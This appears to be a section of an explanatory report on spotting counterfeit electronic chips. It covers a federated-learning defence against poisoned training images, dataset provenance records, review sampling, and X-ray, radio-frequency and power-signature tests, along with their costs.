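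- The outlier fraction, F, is the share of the client's embeddings that lie beyond the threshold for their class.
- The mean shift, M, is the distance between the client's average embedding and the reference average, averaged over the classes.
- The cluster score, C, looks for pockets of unusual images. The server mixes the client's embeddings with the reference ones and splits them into two groups. A group is suspicious if it is compact, consists mostly of the client's images, and lies far from the reference images.

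The server combines the measures into a suspicion score:

S = w_F·F^p + w_M·M + w_C·C

The three weights set how much each measure counts. An exponent p above 1 reduces small outlier fractions proportionally more than large ones. With p = 2, for example, clients with outlier fractions of 0.1 and 0.9 get 0.01 and 0.81, so the second value is 81 times the first instead of nine times. Lodge and colleagues gave the outlier fraction the highest weight but did not publish the weights or p, so another team could not reproduce the scores exactly.

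### Mahalanobis distance

To find outliers, the server uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from an average relative to the usual spread in that direction:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the embedding, μ is the class average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, with an average of (0, 0), variances of 1 and 4, and no correlation. The formula divides each number's squared deviation by that number's variance, so the point (2, 2) is √(4/1 + 4/4) = √5, or about 2.24, from the average. The first number contributes four times as much as the second because it normally varies less.

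Correlation between the two numbers changes the distance. If they tend to rise together, with a covariance of 1, the distance of (2, 2) falls to 2. The distance of (2, −2) is about 3.06, because one number is high while the other is low. An image can therefore be an outlier even if each number in its embedding is unremarkable on its own.

Real embeddings are much longer. A common size of vision transformer produces embeddings of 768 numbers. If a class has fewer than 769 reference images, its covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula needs an adjustment. Lodge and colleagues say that the reference set need not be large, but they don't state its size or the length of their embeddings. A laboratory with a few dozen reference photographs would have to simplify the matrix and should then check the threshold on other genuine images.

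### Results with 50 clients

Lodge and colleagues tested FedEDAuth on the poisoning experiment described earlier, in which five of 50 clients added faint scratches to all their images. The five poisoned clients had the five highest suspicion scores in every trial, and FedEDAuth flagged none of the 45 honest clients. With the poisoned clients removed, the shared model was 94.17% accurate, close to its accuracy without an attack, though the attack had lowered its accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

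Nearly all the poisoned clients' embeddings were outliers, so the scratches evidently had a strong effect on the transformer's embeddings even if they looked faint to a person. The test was also fairly easy because the poisoned clients used only five scratch patterns and altered every image.

A second experiment varied the share of images that the poisoned clients altered. FedEDAuth still separated these clients from the honest ones at 90% and 70%, but at 50% one of them overlapped with the honest group. Lodge and colleagues argue that such weak poisoning does little harm because averaging dilutes it. This is plausible, but they do not report the model's accuracy at 50%.

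The perfect score is also less precise than it sounds. If the clients were independent, flagging none of the 45 honest clients would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-flag rate of up to about 6%, and catching all five poisoned clients with a miss rate of up to 45%. More trials with the same images would narrow these ranges only a little.

Lodge and colleagues tested only one type of attack, and did not test an adversary who knew about the defence and adapted to it. They left attacks that use deliberately wrong labels or directly change model updates for later work. Wrong labels matter particularly for chips because they also arise by accident. If an honest distributor labels a convincing fake as genuine, the fake's embedding will probably lie close to those of genuine chips, and FedEDAuth will then accept it.

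FedEDAuth could also flag honest companies whose images differ from the rest, as Lodge and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiment, one collection was divided among all the clients. Excluding a company with unusual parts would also exclude images that the shared model lacked. It would be better to treat a high score as a reason to examine some of the company's parts.

Finally, the method assumes that the reference set is clean. In the experiment, "clean" could only mean that the images had none of the attacker's scratches, because nobody had verified that the chips in the IC-ChipNet pictures were genuine.

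### Keeping records of the images

Good records can help with errors that no statistical check would detect. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and American, Australian, New Zealand and British cybersecurity agencies, recommends a signed log of where data came from and how it changed. New entries go at the end of the log, and nobody can alter old ones without being detected. Each person who revises the data signs the revision.

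The guidance also recommends storing a cryptographic hash of the data, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so a developer can check the images before each training run and stop if any code does not match. For a collection of chip photographs, each entry could include the following:

| Entry | Later use |
|---|---|
| Supplier, invoice and lot code | Finding every image of a lot that proves counterfeit |
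| Evidence for the label, and who assigned it | Separating confirmed labels from guesses |
| Camera, lamp and magnification | Checking that the classes do not differ in lighting |
| Hash of the file | Detecting changes |
| Original photograph, if the image is an altered copy | Removing the copies along with the original |

Suppose a distributor learns that a lot it bought as genuine was counterfeit, and its training set contains 40 photographs of the lot, each with ten altered copies. With these records, it can remove all 440 images and identify every model trained on them. It should also keep the old version of the dataset, so that it can retrain the model on the corrected version and compare the two.

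A hash shows only that a file has not changed. If SparkFun had photographed its fake microcontrollers, labelled them genuine and signed the record, the signature would still have been valid even though the labels were wrong.

NSA's general advice suggests adding clean data, including altered copies of existing images, to outnumber the poisoned examples. This works for chip images only if the developer knows which ones are clean. If ten of 1,000 images are poisoned and the developer makes ten copies of each image, poisoned images still make up 1% of the collection.

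NSA also suggests that slow changes in a model's performance probably reflect natural drift in the data, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. The speed of a change is a reason to investigate, but it is poor evidence of the cause. A chip manufacturer can change its moulding compound from one lot to the next, which would look abrupt, and the poisoning that Lodge and colleagues describe shifts the model gradually over many rounds.

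### Reference parts and held-out counterfeits

Once a laboratory has bought reference parts from the manufacturer or an authorised distributor, preferably from several lots and factories, it should store them apart from ordinary stock. It should not add a part to the reference set just because the model passed it.

When an inspection finds a suspect part, the laboratory should also consult the manufacturer where possible. PJLA, which accredits laboratories, includes this in its checklist of requirements for testing under the AS6171 standard.

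Developers should also keep some confirmed counterfeits out of training and test each new version of the model on them before putting it into use. Suppose the old version misses three of 60 counterfeits and the new one misses the same three plus six others. If the two versions were equally good, all six differences would favor the same version only about 3% of the time. The developers should delay the new version and check what changed in the training set.

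### Reviewing passed parts as well as flagged ones

People normally review the parts that a model flags, which reveals false alarms but not misses. To find misses, reviewers also have to examine some of the parts that the model passed. They should receive both flagged and passed parts without the model's verdict, because knowing it could influence their own. They should also have more evidence than the photograph the model used, or they may repeat its mistake.

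Random review is inefficient when counterfeits are rare. If the model missed half of the 100 counterfeits in the earlier delivery of 100,000 parts, reviewers would have to examine about 5,500 randomly chosen passed parts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50 missed counterfeits.

Sampling by reel works much better when whole reels are counterfeit. Taking three parts from each reel in a 50-reel delivery requires only 150 examinations and is certain to include three parts from any completely fake reel. The Center for Advanced Life Cycle Engineering at the University of Maryland (CALCE, 2022) describes a similar division of labour in AS6171. In its example for a moderate-risk purchase, inspectors give the whole lot a general visual check and examine a sample in detail.

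### Why a second kind of evidence helps

In the same delivery, Lodge and colleagues' model would flag about 95 counterfeits and 6,100 genuine parts. Suppose a second test catches 90% of counterfeits and flags 1% of genuine parts, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. If the buyer runs it only on the flagged parts, about 86 counterfeits and 61 genuine parts remain. Precision rises from 1.5% to about 58%, but the second test misses about nine counterfeits that the model had caught.

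The buyer could instead run both tests on every part and reject any part that either test flags. This would catch more than 99 of the 100 counterfeits but increase the number of false alarms to about 7,000.

A second test helps less if it tends to miss the same parts as the first. A carefully cleaned recycled chip may look normal in a photograph, and also in an X-ray because its silicon is genuine. A second photograph from another camera would probably add less than a test that measures something other than the surface.

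### X-ray images

An X-ray image can show the size and position of the silicon and the wires that connect it to the leads. In *Real Time Automated Counterfeit Integrated Circuit Detection using X-ray Microscopy*, Mahmood, Latorre Carmona and colleagues tested automated detection from X-ray images on 32 Intel flash memory chips, 14 genuine and 18 counterfeit. Some counterfeits contained the wrong silicon, while others looked very similar to the genuine chips but had their wires arranged differently.

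The program aligned the images, calculated the texture codes described earlier, and passed them to a classifier. A neural network classified all 16 test chips correctly. An older type of classifier, a support vector machine, also caught all nine counterfeits but rejected two of the seven genuine chips. The results are encouraging, especially for the counterfeits that differed only in their wiring. But with only nine counterfeits tested, the true miss rate could be as high as 28%.

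Taking and classifying each image took about two seconds, far less time than computed tomography, which combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. However, a flat image can be less informative. SparkFun's fake and genuine microcontrollers looked much alike in X-rays even though they contained different chips.

Modern packages are harder to inspect with X-rays. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) explains that layers and materials of similar density can hide details and make inspection slower and more expensive. In its example, a detailed three-dimensional scan of an Nvidia Tesla P100 processor could not adequately resolve some of the fine wiring layers.

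### Radio-frequency signals

Radio waves can also probe a chip without opening it. The chip's materials and circuits affect the signal that comes back, so a counterfeit may respond differently from a genuine part. *Counterfeit IC Detection Using RF Excited Signals and AI-assisted Classification* (Chuang, Lai and Griffith, 2025) describes a system NIST is developing that sends radio-frequency signals into the chip and analyses the response with machine learning.

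NIST wants the system to be cheap, quick to deploy and good at intercepting counterfeits, partly because X-ray microscopes are hard to deploy widely. These are aims, not evidence of how many counterfeits the system catches. Chuang and colleagues note that radio-frequency detection generally needs a precise setup, advanced signal processing and a wide range of frequencies. A small distributor would benefit only if NIST could build most of that complexity into the instrument.

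### Power signatures

An electrical test can detect a chip that looks genuine but works differently inside. In *Electronics authentication using electrical measurements and machine learning*, Carta, Urru and colleagues tested fake amplifiers this way, the kind of part that caused the trouble at Oklahoma State University.

Analog Devices, an American chipmaker, has tested a method based on power use. In EDGE AI POD's *Got Fake Chips?*, two of its engineers describe tests on 1,000 DS28E54 chips, which use cryptography to prove that a product is genuine. They recorded each chip's power signals as it started up and wrote to memory, then reduced each recording to 1,024 values. They used 750 of the chips to train an autoencoder, this time on signals instead of images, and kept the other 250 for testing.

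The autoencoder separated the genuine chips from the others perfectly, and it needs less than 60 kilobytes of memory, so it can run on a small microcontroller. But the "clones" in the test were closely related Analog Devices products. The engineers argue that a model that can tell such similar chips apart should easily detect a cheap copy from another factory. That may well be right, but unlike a related product, a real clone is made to imitate this particular chip. The engineers know that real clones of their authenticator chips exist, so testing some would be the obvious next step. They also still have to test the method under other environmental conditions and with more manufacturing variation.

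In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) used power measurements to look for altered software in a microcontroller. Their model caught 93.2% of the altered recordings while flagging 1% of the normal ones. All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the method was not tested against ordinary differences between chips. The model caught nearly all recordings of two kinds of alteration and about half of a third. It caught none of a fourth, because the test program never ran the altered part of the software.

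The measuring equipment can also affect the result. In *Power Spectrum Analysis-Based Counterfeit Screening*, Richman, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) compared a dedicated system from the company Chiplytics with ordinary bench equipment on three sets of logic chips that performed the same function. The Chiplytics system grouped the chips correctly at every voltage tested, while the bench equipment gave inconsistent results at the two laboratories. Although some of the researchers work for Chiplytics, the results suggest that a power signature measured in one laboratory may not serve as a reference in another, just as a photograph may not if the lighting is different.

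### Cost and delay

The strongest tests are too slow to use on every part. Thummala and colleagues say X-ray tomography and destructive analysis take hours to weeks per part. Standard test methods take several hours per part, according to slides from the University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018), so laboratories use them on samples.

A cheap photograph of every part can help a company decide which parts to put through slower tests. X-raying the roughly 6,200 flagged parts in the example would take about three and a half hours at two seconds each, plus handling time. A laboratory could then examine a sample of those that still looked suspect. Electrical tests need a socket and test program for each type of chip, so they are easier to justify for parts that a company buys often. Thummala and colleagues suggest testing parts when they arrive, before they reach the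 assembly line.

Laboratory fees are hardest to justify for small orders. The distributor AERI writes in *Counterfeit Parts* that in-depth testing costs at least $400 per lot, and that it has sometimes bought the last 100 available parts for $200, divided among four lots. Testing all four lots would cost at least $1,600, eight times the price of the parts.

Whether testing is worthwhile depends more on the loss a counterfeit could cause than on the price of the parts, because the loss can be much larger. If a missed counterfeit lot would cost $50,000 and a $400 test catches 80% of counterfeit lots, the test pays for itself when at least one lot in 100 is counterfeit. If the loss would be only $500, the test would pay for itself only if every lot were counterfeit. Delay adds to the cost of testing, and could cost more than the laboratory fee if a production line is waiting for the parts.

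AS6171 relies on a similar judgement, with five levels of risk. SAE has updated the standard, so buyers should ask which edition a laboratory uses. The University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) included a course on the changes.

### When the evidence conflicts

The verdict may remain uncertain even after several tests. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, describes an investigation of suspect memory chips that used seven methods, including microscopy, X-rays, opening the package, electrical tests and discussions with the manufacturer. No single method gave clear evidence, but together the results supported the conclusion that the chips were suspect.

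Chips can also pass laboratory tests and still be suspect. In CALCE's *Evaluating Risk When Evidence Diverges*, an accredited laboratory examined an old type of chip under AS6171 and found no sign of counterfeiting in visual, destructive or electrical tests. But the original manufacturer's successor could not find the lot in its records and advised treating the chips as suspect.

Missing records are weaker evidence than a date code that the manufacturer knows to be false, because old records can disappear when a company changes hands. The new owner could check how many lots of known origin are also missing from its files. If many are, the missing record is only weak evidence against this lot. If nearly all are present, the missing record is more worrying, because overproduced chips could pass every physical test and still have no record.
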